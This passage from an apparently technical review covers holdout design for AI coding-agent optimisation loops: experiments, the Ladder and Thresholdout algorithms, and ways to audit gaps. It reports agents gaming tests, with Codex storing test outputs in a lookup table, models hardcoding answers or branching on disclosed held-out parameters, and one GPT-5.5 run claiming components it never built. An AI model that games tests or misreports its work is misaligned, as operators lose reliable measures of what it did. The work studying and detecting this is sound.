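As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied only whether the model is told that a holdout exists. The closest, *Where Autonomy Belongs* (November 2026), varies what agents know about the visible benchmark rather than whether they know about a holdout. It compares agents that can read the scorer's source code, including the fixed test cases, with agents that cannot. Access raised scores on the original tests by 0.093 on average, but by only 0.009 on new kinds of signal and noise. On the new data, one of the three systems kept a gain of 0.066, while the other two each lost 0.020.

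Askarbekuly and colleagues say the most valuable follow-up to their work would be an experiment that tells the model about the holdout and changes nothing else. This experiment would need few resources for their task. The table shows the two changes most likely to have stopped Codex from hardcoding, and which combinations of them the researchers have tried.

| | Failure reports show the correct verses | Failure reports withhold them |
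|---|---|---|
| Agent not told about the holdout | Study 1: hardcoding in 3 of 3 runs | Not tested |
| Agent told about the holdout | Not tested | Study 2: hardcoding in 0 of 3 runs |

A new experiment would test all four combinations of whether Codex knows about the holdout and whether it can see the correct verses. Every run would use the 151 visible recordings, the same holdout and fresh copies of the files. If Codex still hardcodes answers when it knows about the holdout and can see the verses, disclosure is not enough to prevent hardcoding. If it stops hardcoding when it doesn't know about the holdout and can't see the verses, disclosure is not necessary. Four runs per combination would make 16 runs of at most an hour each. With that many, a result where every run hardcodes in one combination and none does in another would arise by chance only one time in 35.

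For optimised code in general, the main thing to separate is information from instruction, because both the Quran study and the ban in AgentPressureBench mixed the two. Four prompts would do this:

| Prompt | Added text |
|---|---|
| Control | None |
| Instruction only | "Write code that performs well on every valid input." |
| Disclosure only | "After you finish, we will also measure the program on inputs outside the benchmark." |
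| Both | Both sentences |

Everything else has to stay the same, including the visible benchmark, the feedback and the number of rounds. The operator measures every finished program on the holdout, whether or not the prompt mentioned it, and never reports the result to the model. The runs should be in random order because providers update their models. In the Quran studies, the Claude and Codex runs took place on different days.

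The main outcome should be the speedup on the holdout, which distinguishes a message that improves the program from one that only lowers the visible score. Saving every candidate, not just the winners, is also useful. If special cases become rarer among the candidates but stay as common among the finished programs, the message has influenced the model but selection has cancelled the effect.

This experiment needs many more runs than the Quran task, where Codex had hardcoded answers every time. By the earlier estimates, detecting a 20% difference in speedup takes at least 80 tasks, and detecting a halving of the failure rate takes about 145 runs per prompt. In the four-prompt design, half the runs contain the disclosure and half contain the instruction, so the same runs can measure both effects, as long as neither sentence changes the effect of the other. Testing that assumption takes about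 four times as many runs as detecting an effect of the same size.

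## Giving the model the holdout's contents or scores

A model told only that a holdout exists has to work out what general code would look like. An operator can also describe the held-out inputs, show the model similar ones, or report its code's scores on the holdout while it is still working. Some of this leads to better programs, but it also lets the model optimise for the inputs meant for testing its code.

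### Naming the held-out configuration

In the kernel experiment, three of the twelve cryptographic task descriptions included the held-out configuration by mistake. The description for the Keccak hash function gave the parameters of SHAKE128, the held-out variant. Gemini's kernel checked for exactly those values and ran a dedicated fast path when it found them. Another task was the number-theoretic transform from Kyber, an encryption scheme that does its arithmetic modulo 3,329. The task description also listed the held-out modulus, 8,380,417, which the signature scheme Dilithium uses, and GPT-5.5 wrote a separate routine for each modulus.

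Gallego then repeated the three tasks as a controlled experiment. Each model worked on each task twice with the same tests, once with the original description and once with the held-out details removed from everything it saw. The table gives each final kernel's speedup on the holdout, and "branch" marks kernels with code written specifically for the held-out configuration.

| Task | Model | Details disclosed | Details removed |
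|---|---|---|---|
| Keccak hash | Opus 4.7 | 14.03 | 15.95 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.30 (branch) | 11.01 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 10.49 (branch) | 10.53 |
| Kyber transform | Opus 4.7 | wrong results | 2.29 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 2.31 (branch) | 0.68 |
| Hash chains | Opus 4.7 | 17.43 | 16.82 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.33 (branch) | 20.32 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 20.90 | 20.79 (branch) |

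None of the four branches from the disclosed runs appeared in the runs without the details. One new branch did appear, in GPT-5.5's hash-chain kernel, but it was the lucky guess at a standard hash width described earlier. The number of kernels that passed on the holdout hardly changed, though, with seven of nine passing with the details and eight of nine without them.

The branches were unnecessary for Keccak because SHAKE128 repeats the visible variant's core computation with different parameters, so a fast general kernel is fast on both. The Kyber task is different because the larger modulus changes the arithmetic. When GPT-5.5 was told about the larger modulus, its kernel ran 1.90 times as fast as the original on the visible benchmark and 2.31 times as fast on the holdout. When it was not told, its kernel ran 2.95 times as fast as the original on the visible benchmark but only 0.68 times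 as fast on the holdout.

By the usual measure, the first of these kernels has no gap and the second has a large one. But the first kernel's holdout result comes from a routine written for that one modulus, so it is weak evidence of how the kernel would perform on a third, such as the 12,289 used in the Falcon signature scheme. Gallego did not time either kernel on a third modulus. Because GPT-5.5 had been given a description of the holdout, the holdout tested whether the model had followed that description rather than how the kernel handles an unfamiliar modulus.

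Gallego treats the fall from 2.31 to 0.68 as a failure that the disclosure had been hiding. That is plausible, but it rests on one run with each description. The other two models, Opus and Gemini, failed with the details and passed without them, although neither wrote a branch in either run. Neither had failed in the original experiment, which used the same leaky description, so results on this task evidently vary a good deal between identical runs. The experiment is convincing evidence that the branches came from the description, since a model is unlikely to hit on the exact parameters of SHAKE128 by chance. It is much weaker evidence on whether disclosure usually raises the holdout score.

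The task description should still include real requirements. If users need the Dilithium modulus, it belongs there and probably in the visible benchmark too, and the operator then needs a new holdout. Listing the supported values can work well. On one hashing task, the description listed three state sizes and Opus tuned its code equally for all of them. The code ran slightly faster than the original kernel on the held-out size.

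### Showing the model similar tests

An operator can also reveal what kind of test the holdout contains while withholding the tests themselves. Zhao and colleagues tried this on some of the software projects in SpecBench, where the visible tests normally check one feature at a time and the holdout tests combine features. They kept the holdout fixed and compared the original visible tests with two larger sets. One added tests that combine features, and the other also included combinations about as hard as those in the holdout.

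The results varied widely between projects. Adding combined tests cut the gap from 35 percentage points to 9 for an SQL database, widened it by 25 points for a C compiler, and barely changed it for several other projects.

The database shows how more tests can supply missing information. Agents often wrote separate code for joining tables and for grouping rows, and the grouping code could not find columns from a joined table. Tests of single features never trigger this fault, but a visible query that joins and then groups does, which gives an agent capable of restructuring the code a reason to do so. A failing test is also much harder to overlook than a sentence in the specification.

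Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra tests made conflicting demands on the compiler's tightly connected code, so the difficulty was apparently not a lack of information. An agent may know exactly which combinations fail and still be unable to build a compiler that handles them all. It can also patch individual cases, and the "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs came from this same project.

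The gap is an unreliable measure here because the visible tests changed. If an agent fails many of the added tests, its visible score drops and the gap shrinks, even if the program is no better. This could explain some of the database's improvement. The compiler result is easier to interpret. Agents already scored close to full marks on the original visible tests, so a 25-point rise in the gap must mostly reflect a lower holdout score.

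An easy way to find out which situation applies is to show the agent one failing held-out test and see whether its fix also repairs other failures of the same type. If it does, the agent lacked information, and showing it more tests like that one should help. If only the disclosed test starts to pass, showing it more probably won't help. Either way, the disclosed test no longer belongs in the holdout.

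### Letting the agent run the tests

An agent can also learn from tests it cannot read. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot coding agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive table from Microsoft's Fluent UI. The original is written in React, a framework for web interfaces. Its code served as the specification for the agent's version, which had to be a reusable library for another framework, Angular. A suite of 222 tests checked the result in a browser, for example by clicking a column heading and looking for the sort arrow.

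Six runs had no access to the tests. In the other twelve, the agent could run them as often as it liked and saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. Half of these twelve runs used a cautious prompt and half a looser one. The cautious prompt included instructions to use the test command, wild-test, "as a development aid, not as the goal" and to stop when the agent believed the work was "complete and correct". The looser prompt omitted the warning and some of the guidance on how to work, and its instruction was to stop "when wild-test passes and you've covered what the task requires". All 18 runs had the same task description, with an explicit request for reusable components and not one large demo.

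Browser tests need a page to run on, so an agent that used them had to build a demo around its library. Ma and colleagues checked whether the demo relied on the library for four functions: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and navigating by keyboard.

| Access to tests | Runs | Tests passed (of 222) | Runs with unused or missing library functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 148–189 | 0 |
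| Cautious prompt | 6 | 221–222 in five runs, 161 in one | 2 |
| Looser prompt | 6 | 221–222 | 5 |

The run that passed only 161 tests never ran the suite. In seven of the eleven runs that did run it, the demo contained its own version of at least one function, and the library either held a second version that nothing called or had none. One GPT-5.5 run passed 221 tests with a single 1,758-line file and no library, but its closing message listed sorting, selection and resizing among the finished components.

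To confirm that library code was unused, Ma and colleagues replaced the library's working methods with empty ones and reran the relevant tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run with the same prompt, whose demo did use the library, the number of passing tests fell from 29 to 17. Disabling the twelve library functions they had classed as unused made no difference, while disabling any of three they had classed as used made tests fail.

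The table makes the first six runs look more comparable to the runs with tests than they are. The agents in the first six built no demo, so they had nowhere to put a duplicate, and the researchers wrote a demo for each library afterwards. Still, all six delivered real, if incomplete, libraries, whereas three of the runs with tests left out at least one function entirely.

The effect of the wording is uncertain, because chance alone would produce the difference between two affected runs and five about a quarter of the time, and the prompts differed in several ways. The model seems to matter at least as much as the wording. GPT-5.5 left functions unused or missing in all five runs in which it ran the tests, including both with the cautious prompt. Claude did so in two of six.

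Claude's other four runs are the best argument for giving an agent test results. They passed all 222 tests with the library in use, while Claude's runs without the tests passed 165 to 189. The agent used the feedback to find real faults and fixed them in the right place.

The agents could run all 222 tests, so the tests were part of the visible benchmark even though the test code was hidden. The researchers held back no other behavioural tests, so they did not measure a gap between visible and held-out scores. The agents' code fell short on a requirement that the tests did not cover. The operator could have covered it by supplying a demo that calls the library, as the researchers did for the first six runs.

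### How reported scores use up a holdout

Reporting only the holdout score to a model can have the same effect as letting it run the tests. If the model keeps every change that raises the score, it keeps changes that scored well by luck, and the holdout becomes a visible benchmark. The bound on feedback bits implies that the possible error grows with the amount of information reported.

Two algorithms from 2015 limit how much they reveal about the holdout. Both come from research on people who repeatedly test ideas on the same data, and with either one, the operator's software controls the holdout.

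### The Ladder

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, reports a new score only when it clearly beats the best one reported so far. For scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better, it works as follows:

```
best = 0
for each new program:
    s = the program's score on the holdout
    if s > best + η:
        best = s, rounded to the nearest multiple of η
    report best
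```

The operator chooses the margin η in advance. The table shows an invented run with η = 0.05.

| Program | Holdout score | Must exceed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.612 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.641 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.688 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.655 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.741 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The model is never told that program 5 beat program 3 or that program 4 fell behind. Small improvements still register once they add up to more than the margin.

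This defeats the majority-vote attack on the contest with 10,000 yes/no answers. The entrant's first random list scores about 50%, and a later list would have to exceed 55%, ten standard deviations above chance, to change the reported score. The entrant therefore cannot tell which lists were slightly better.

The Ladder protects the holdout by limiting the number of possible sequences of replies. With η = 0.05, the reported score has only 21 possible values and can never fall. Over 1,000 rounds, the model could therefore submit about 2^144 different programs, compared with about 2^1,000 when each reply is a plain yes or no. By the same formula as before, the holdout needs about 5,100 tests instead of 35,000 to keep every measured score within 0.1 of the truth at 95% confidence. Rounding can add an error of up to 0.025 to the reported score. Over ten rounds, however, the Ladder needs more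 tests than yes/no replies do, about 970 compared with 530, because each of its replies can carry more information.

Blum and Hardt's guarantee holds for any strategy, but it requires that the holdout be a random sample from the inputs of interest and that only one participant receive the replies. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) extends the analysis to one participant with M accounts. The number of tests needed to keep the error below ε then grows in proportion to M/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors. Optimisation loops that share a holdout and learn from each other's results are in the same position as these accounts. Ten such loops would need roughly ten times as many tests as one, and halving the error would take eight times as many.

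### Thresholdout

Thresholdout works from a different idea, which is to consult the holdout freely but reveal its result only when the visible score is misleading. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe it for a training set and a holdout. In an optimisation loop, the visible benchmark takes the place of the training set:

```
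for each new program:
    if the budget is 0: give no answer
    if |visible score − holdout score| > T + noise:
        report the holdout score + fresh noise
        reduce the budget by 1
    otherwise:
        report the visible score
```

The threshold T is the largest difference the operator will tolerate, and the budget limits how many times the algorithm may reveal a holdout score. In this invented run, T is 0.04 and the budget starts at 2.

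| Program | Visible | Holdout | Threshold with noise | Reported | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.045 | 0.70 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.78 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.043 | 0.764 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.036 | 0.734 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.80 | – | no answer | 0 |

For the first two programs, the model receives a score it already had, so it learns only that the holdout score is roughly the same. Program 3 scores much higher on the visible benchmark, but the reply shows that almost none of the gain carried over to the holdout. By program 5 the model has used up the budget, and it gets no credit for a real improvement.

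Because of the noise, replacing any single test in the holdout would barely change the probability of each reply, so a long series of replies can't reveal much about particular tests. The holdout has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of programs checked, but roughly with the square root of the budget. A model that keeps overfitting therefore needs a much larger holdout than one whose visible scores are accurate.

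Like the Ladder's guarantee, this one requires a randomly drawn holdout, scores with a fixed range, and no other way for the model to learn about the tests. Speedups have no upper limit, so an operator would have to cap them or score each configuration as pass or fail.

Thresholdout is also a poor fit for the usual holdout for optimised code. If the holdout deliberately contains different sizes or parameters from the visible benchmarks, even a perfectly general program may score differently on the two sets. Thresholdout then treats the difference in difficulty as overfitting and uses up its budget within a few rounds. Comparing speedups over the starting program reduces this problem but does not remove it. With one held-out configuration, as in Gallego's study, neither algorithm helps, because there is no sample from which to estimate performance elsewhere. Both algorithms only keep a reported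 score accurate and do not help the model write general code.

### What agents lose without scores

Withholding all results would avoid these complications, but it has a drawback. In HPCAgent-Bench, Budanaz and colleagues compared agents that could call the scoring tool as often as they liked with agents that had no scoring tool. Every agent made one final submission, which was graded on inputs that the tool never used. They tested three openly available models: Qwen3.8-27B, Kimi-K2.7 and OSS-120B.

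On 40 short loop kernels, the agents without scores achieved 0.86 times the speedup of the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 0.95. On 40 scientific kernels, the ratio was 0.81 (0.69 to 0.94). These ratios include only kernels that both groups solved. The agents without scores also solved fewer kernels, by 5.6 percentage points on the loop kernels and 8.3 on the scientific ones, though the second difference could be due to chance. They used about 70% as many tokens as the others on the loop kernels and about 56% as many on the scientific ones, by the benchmark's weighted count.

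The final grade used fresh inputs, so the extra speed was not just a better fit to the inputs used to compute the scores. But the fresh inputs came from the same generators, so the experiment does not test whether the extra speed carries over to other kinds of input.

The comparison also doesn't show that agents need holdout scores. The scoring tool steered the agents' work, so its inputs were a visible benchmark by the definition used here, and the agents without the tool had no benchmark at all. A model in an ordinary optimisation loop already receives visible scores, and nobody has measured how much it would gain from also receiving holdout scores. One related result suggests that the gain may be small. Budanaz and colleagues also let agents submit as many times as they wanted, in addition to using the scoring tool, and two models tested on the loop kernels did not produce faster code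 as a result.

### Dividing the tests into three sets

An operator who wants to give the model some feedback on unfamiliar inputs and still have a trustworthy final score can divide the tests into three sets. The model sees its full results on the visible set and uses them to guide each revision. During the work, it also occasionally receives coarse results from a checkpoint set. The operator leaves a sealed set unused until after choosing the final program.

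For the matrix routine, the visible set could remain the sizes 256, 512 and 1,024. The checkpoint set might contain 360 sizes drawn at random between 100 and 2,000. After every sixth round, the harness would run the incumbent on all 360 and measure the share of sizes at which it is correct and at least as fast as the starting program. The harness would report to the model only whether that share had reached 95%. A negative result would show that the code for other sizes needs work, but not which sizes.

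Thirty rounds would give five such replies, or five bits. By the earlier formula, 360 cases are then enough to keep the measured share from exceeding the true one by more than 10 points in any of the checked programs, with 95% confidence. The detailed timings on the visible set add no bits, because they contain no information about which checkpoint sizes the operator drew. If the operator also uses the checkpoint set to choose between prompts or finished runs, those choices add to the total.

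The sealed set needs about 150 random cases for the same margin, since nothing has adapted to it. It should also cover requirements that the other sets might miss. For example, it could include matrices that are mostly zeros for the matrix routine, or a demo that the agent did not write for a library. The task description should mention these requirements in general terms, so that a program does not fail because the agent was never told about them.

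HPCAgent-Bench already uses secret seeds to separate the last two sets, although it allows unlimited calls to the scoring tool. When a generator can easily produce new inputs, the operator can also redraw the checkpoint set during a long run so that the model cannot gradually adapt to one sample.

The sealed set can be used for a final score only once. If the operator changes the prompt or restarts the loop because of that score, the next attempt's final score must come from a newly drawn sealed set. The old set can serve as checkpoint tests for that attempt.

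## Measuring a gap and finding its cause

If the loop's final program scores lower on the holdout than on the visible benchmark, the two scores alone are not enough to identify the cause. The program may have overfitted, the holdout tests may be harder, or they may include kinds of input that the program never handled well. The remedy depends on the cause. Overfitting calls for more visible tests or a shorter loop, and a missing kind of input may belong in the visible benchmark, but a gap caused by harder tests doesn't indicate a defect in the program.

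### Six scores instead of two

The operator needs two kinds of held-out cases. Fresh cases are new inputs of the same kind as the visible ones, drawn in the same way. Shifted cases differ in some respect that matters to users, such as size or data distribution. The gap between the visible and the shifted cases then splits into two parts:

visible − shifted = (visible − fresh) + (fresh − shifted)

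The score on the visible cases minus the score on the fresh cases measures adaptive overfitting, because the loop selected programs on the visible cases and never used the fresh ones. The fresh score minus the score on the shifted cases measures the effect of the change in distribution. For speedups, the comparisons are ratios instead of differences.

The operator also scores the starting program on all three sets and subtracts any gap it already shows, because some sets may have harder tests than others. This is the same as comparing how much the optimised program gained on each set.

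Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) used a similar decomposition for image classifiers in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but improvements on the old test set came with even larger improvements on the new one. If years of competition on the old set had caused the drop, later improvements should have carried over only partly. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that adaptive overfitting explained little of the drop.

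### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a program reads the due date from scanned invoices. The visible benchmark has 200 invoices from one group of suppliers. The operator also has 400 fresh invoices from the same suppliers and 400 from other suppliers.

| | Visible (200) | Fresh (400) | Shifted (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 61% | 60% | 50% |
| Optimised program | 95% | 85% | 70% |
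| Gain in points | 34 | 25 | 20 |
| Invoices newly right | 69 | 112 | 100 |
| Invoices newly wrong | 1 | 12 | 20 |

The optimised program has a gap of 25 points, with 10 between its visible and fresh scores and 15 between its fresh and shifted scores. The starting program already had gaps of 1 and 10 points, so most of the gap between fresh and shifted scores existed before the loop began. Subtracting the starting gaps leaves 9 points of adaptive overfitting and 5 points due to the change of suppliers.

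Both programs read the same invoices, so only the invoices on which they differ affect the uncertainty. If f invoices out of N are newly right and b are newly wrong, the gain is (f − b)/N, and its standard error is

√( f + b − (f − b)²/N ) / N

This gives 3.4 points for the visible set and 2.5 points for each of the others. The standard error of a difference between two gains is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is 4.2 points for visible minus fresh. The 95% interval for adaptive overfitting is 9 ± 8.3, or roughly 1 to 17 points. For the change of suppliers it is 5 ± 7, or −2 to 12.

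So the program has probably overfitted, by an uncertain amount, and may have no particular weakness on new suppliers. Collecting more fresh invoices would narrow the first interval only a little. Even with an unlimited number, it would still be about ±6.7 points, because the visible set has only 200 invoices. If invoices from one supplier look alike, the intervals are too narrow, and the operator should treat suppliers, not invoices, as the independent units.

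None of this is a reason to reject the program. It gained about 20 points on invoices from suppliers it had never seen.

### What counts as the same kind of input

How the gap divides between overfitting and a change of distribution depends on what the visible benchmark is meant to represent. In the matrix example, the speedup is 5 at the three visible sizes and 2 at n = 1,000. If fresh cases are new matrices of the same three sizes, the fresh speedup is also 5, and the whole 2.5-fold gap counts as a change of distribution. If the three sizes stand for all sizes from 100 to 2,000, a fresh case is a matrix of a new size, the fresh speedup is about 2, and the same gap counts as overfitting.

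Either choice is defensible if the operator states it. But a gap classed as "change of distribution" can still come from special cases for the visible sizes. The round 1 version was twice as fast at every size, including 1,000, so the gap can't be explained by n = 1,000 being a hard size to speed up.

Gallego's kernel experiment had no separate set of fresh cases, so its gaps can't be split this way. This is one reason the causes had to be found by reading the code.

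### Visible and held-out cases from one pool

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) suits the method better. It is a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other AI agents. In five of its 25 tasks, the coding agent receives a working program, such as one that answers questions by searching the web, and has five rounds to improve it. The visible and held-out cases come from the same pool, and the researchers scored the starting program on both. If the cases were divided at random, any difference between the gain on the visible cases and the gain on the held-out cases must be due to adaptive overfitting or chance.

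Over 25 runs (five models on each of the five tasks), the average gain was 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. The 95% interval for the held-out gain, based on the per-run results, is about −4 to 7 points, so it isn't clear that the programs improved at all.

Some of the 11-point difference comes from code written for the visible cases, which Wang and colleagues found in 14 of the 25 runs. On a benchmark of office tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a program that looked for keywords in each request and then followed instructions for the kinds of task in the visible set. The program's score rose by 59 points on the visible set and fell by 15 on the holdout.

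Lucky selection probably explains much of the rest. The visible sets contained only 10 to 50 cases, and in 19 runs the winning round beat the runner-up by at most one case. With 20 pass/fail cases and a pass rate of 50%, the best of five equally good programs would score about 13 percentage points above its true pass rate if the programs' errors were independent. The actual figure is lower because all five run on the same cases.

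The individual runs are much less informative than the average. Wang and colleagues measured the same starting program five times on the same 40 held-out office tasks, and its score ranged from 21 to 68. If an operator measured the starting program only once and got a low score, almost any candidate could look like an improvement. Programs that call a language model while running need several measurements on every set.

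In ten other *AgentSWE* tasks, coding agents built a program from scratch, with two visible cases and six held-out ones. The eleven runs that finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. This gap can't be split by cause, because there is no starting program and the held-out cases deliberately test written requirements that the visible ones leave out.

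The cause is clear for one of the eleven. Qwen3.6 had to build an agent that analyses databases. It wrote a 2,073-line script that searched each request for phrases from the two visible cases and ran queries written for those cases. Five of the six held-out requests matched neither case and ended in an error after a hundredth of a second. The sixth matched, but the query referred to a table that did not exist.

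### When there is no useful starting program

If the starting program fails almost every test, its scores can't be used to correct for difficulty. Another program can replace it, provided that nobody tuned that program to the visible tests.

The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes a comparable study, in which the research organisation METR asked the maintainers of three open-source projects to review AI-written fixes. The maintainers also reviewed human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. They did not know which fixes were AI-written. METR scaled its results to that 68% baseline, so an approval rate of 34% would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the approval rate for the AI fixes was about 24 percentage points below their pass rate on automatic tests.

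Some held-out tests are wrong. OpenAI reviewed SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of programming tasks, and found flaws in roughly 30% of them. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task description asked for a single space while the hidden test expected two. A program that followed the instructions would fail, and the failure would add to the measured gap. Reading a sample of the failed held-out tests first helps avoid blaming the program for a faulty test.

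SpecBench, the set of 30 large software projects described earlier, has the same problem with its starting programs, which are little more than empty outlines. Each project has on average 59 visible tests of single features and 93 held-out tests, mostly of combinations. There are no fresh tests of single features, so the gap between visible and held-out scores reflects both overfitting and the difficulty of combining features.

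The gap had very different causes in two of the programs. For the C compiler, OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

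An SQL database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones because its code for each feature worked separately. New tests of single features would have distinguished it from the lookup table. The lookup table would fail nearly all of them, since it would not contain the new test programs, while the database should pass most. Almost all of the database's 65-point gap would then count as an effect of the change of distribution.

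Zhao and colleagues sorted the finished programs by hand and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Unhandled edge cases and features that did not work together were much more common. This supports the earlier point that most of the gap comes from the difficulty of building a coherent program, not from gaming.

They also tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. The 14.5-point gap came almost entirely from held-out tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid programs, which the visible tests do not cover. The gap can't be overfitting to the visible tests, because nobody had optimised the compiler on SpecBench.

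The compilers that agents wrote during the experiment had a median gap of 55 points. Subtracting 14.5 leaves about 40, which is probably an overestimate of overfitting. Half of the held-out tests come from GCC's test suite, which the supervised compiler was built to pass, so that compiler had an advantage on them. A weaker compiler would also handle combined features less well, even if nobody had tuned it to any tests.

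### Larger programs and longer searches

SpecBench's projects range from about 1,500 to about 110,000 lines. The figure mentioned earlier, 27 points of growth per tenfold increase in length, is for the 90th-percentile gap, which a tenth of runs exceed. The largest gap was 21 points among projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000.

The trend is loose, with length accounting for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The projects also differ in other ways, and some have few tests. The SQL database has 11 held-out tests, so each one changes its score by 9 points.

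Zhao and colleagues measured the gap after every search step and found that the typical gap never fell to zero, while the 90th-percentile gap often grew. One would expect this if later steps mostly add fixes for individual visible tests. It also shows that the gap does not exist only because the search stops before the agent has finished.

In an earlier study by the same researchers, included as an appendix, three models each optimised 43 GPU kernels for 100 steps. The visible score was the speed of the kernel on its own, and the holdout score was how fast a complete neural network trained with that kernel in it. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel became faster but training did not, which was true of 73.8% of the results. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real improvement by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8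 after 100.

Some of these kernels were faulty, for instance because they switched off calculations that training needs. But the definition also includes real improvements. If a kernel takes up 2% of the training time and becomes twice as fast, training takes only 1% less time, which measurement noise can easily hide. The count will also tend to rise with the number of steps simply because more kernels become faster. A fairer test would first time the kernel alone on the input shapes that occur in training, then time it inside the network.

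### Same code, different settings

A gap in speed may come from the build and runtime settings rather than the code. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, had AI agents speed up 32 programs, most of them scientific applications. In one run, the agent changed only the build and runtime settings of GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules. The researchers then ran the unchanged source code under four settings, and its speed ranged from 0.29 to 2.12 times that of the original. With one set of vector instructions switched on, it ran at 2.12 times the original speed with four threads but 0.71 times with one. If the visible benchmark had used four threads and the holdout one, the speedup on the visible benchmark would have been 3.0 times that on the holdout, even though the code was the same.

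The operator therefore has to compile and run both programs in the same way on every set. *Accelerate Bench* includes two controls that are easy to copy:

- The researchers sent each unmodified program through the final evaluation as if it were a candidate. The measured speedups ranged from 0.92 to 1.02, so a holdout speedup of 0.95 need not mean that a program has become slower.
- They also tried standard build and runtime settings without touching the source. Only GROMACS became more than 1.25 times as fast, at 2.23. GPT-6 Astra's three versions of GROMACS reached 2.18 to 2.21, no better than the standard settings alone.

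Correctness can also vary between runs. Liu and colleagues evaluated 173 finished programs two more times, and ten of them passed once and failed once. Most of the ten had numerical errors close to the tolerance. If a program gives a single wrong answer on the holdout, it is worth rerunning it before looking for a bug.

### Model judges and expert audits

If a gap remains after these checks, its cause is in the program. Reading the program can reveal that cause, and a language model can do some of the reading. *EvilGenie*, the set of contest problems described earlier, can be used to compare held-out tests directly with model judges.

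Across all 154 problems and three coding agents, 14 programs passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Gabor and colleagues found that seven of them had hardcoded answers or otherwise cheated, and three used shortcuts that did not solve the problem in general. The other four were the honest attempts described earlier, and each failed only one held-out test, so the number of failures gives some evidence of the cause.

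The judges saw the problem and the finished program, but not the tests. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes. On the nine problems with faulty or overly strict tests, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two cases. Without the tests, it mistook programs that copied a wrong expected answer for programs with honest errors.

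These results somewhat overstate how well the judges did. There were only 12 true cases, and the researchers mainly checked programs that at least one method had flagged, so a shortcut that every method missed would have counted as legitimate. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues point out that the judges in *ImpossibleBench* did much worse on real software projects.

A model that reviews its own optimisation run is even less reliable. In the earlier kernel study by Zhao and colleagues, the share of results counted as reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 61.5% when the model reviewed its progress after a random 15% of steps. But reviewing after 10% or 20% of steps had no such effect, which suggests that chance played a large part. On a set of algorithm problems, the share rose from 44.1% to 64.8% when the model reviewed its progress after every improvement.

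Judges also differ from held-out tests in that they can assess whether an approach looks legitimate, but not whether it works elsewhere. For example, Opus's kernel for carry-less multiplication ran out of registers on larger numbers, but it contained nothing that a judge should have flagged.

*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 12 deliberately slow C programs and checked the results with hidden correctness tests. Some programs that passed were implausibly fast, up to 493 times the original speed. An automatic screen flagged suspicious results, and a human performance expert then read the code and the agents' logs.

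The audit identified seven shortcuts. Four programs produced the expected answers without doing the work, two bypassed required behaviour, and one substituted a file in the build. Cui and colleagues discarded the result from the file substitution, a speedup of 110, and re-evaluated the other six under stricter rules. The new speedups ranged from 1.0 to 13.1, and three were above 10. Agents that took shortcuts could therefore often speed up the program legitimately too.

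Cui and colleagues distinguish a shortcut from legitimate specialisation by asking whether the optimisation would still work if equivalent data replaced the benchmark's. Comparing the code's results on visible and fresh cases answers this more reliably than asking an expert to predict the outcome. The audit also had only one reviewer, who looked mainly at extreme speedups, so a special case that raised a speedup from 3x to 4x would hardly have stood out.

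### Searching the code

The easiest check is a text search of the finished program for the visible sizes, parameters and expected answers. Such a search would have found the branch for d = 2 in Opus's sumcheck kernel, and Askarbekuly and colleagues used one to count hardcoded verse numbers. The reviewer instructions in *PERFOPT-Bench* also list less obvious things to look for, including replaced timing functions, stored results, and code that depends on the clock, the current folder or leftover temporary files.

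Searching a kernel for benchmark values is an unreliable test for overfitting. GPT-5.5's sampling kernel had special versions for the visible dimensions but was still fast on the holdout, and some overfitted kernels contain no benchmark values.

A coverage tool, which records which lines of a program run, finds a different kind of fault. Any line that the visible benchmark never runs is untested, however high the score. In Gemini's kernel for the table lookup proof, a coverage tool would have pointed to the faulty code for the second prime.

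### Replaying the program with one change

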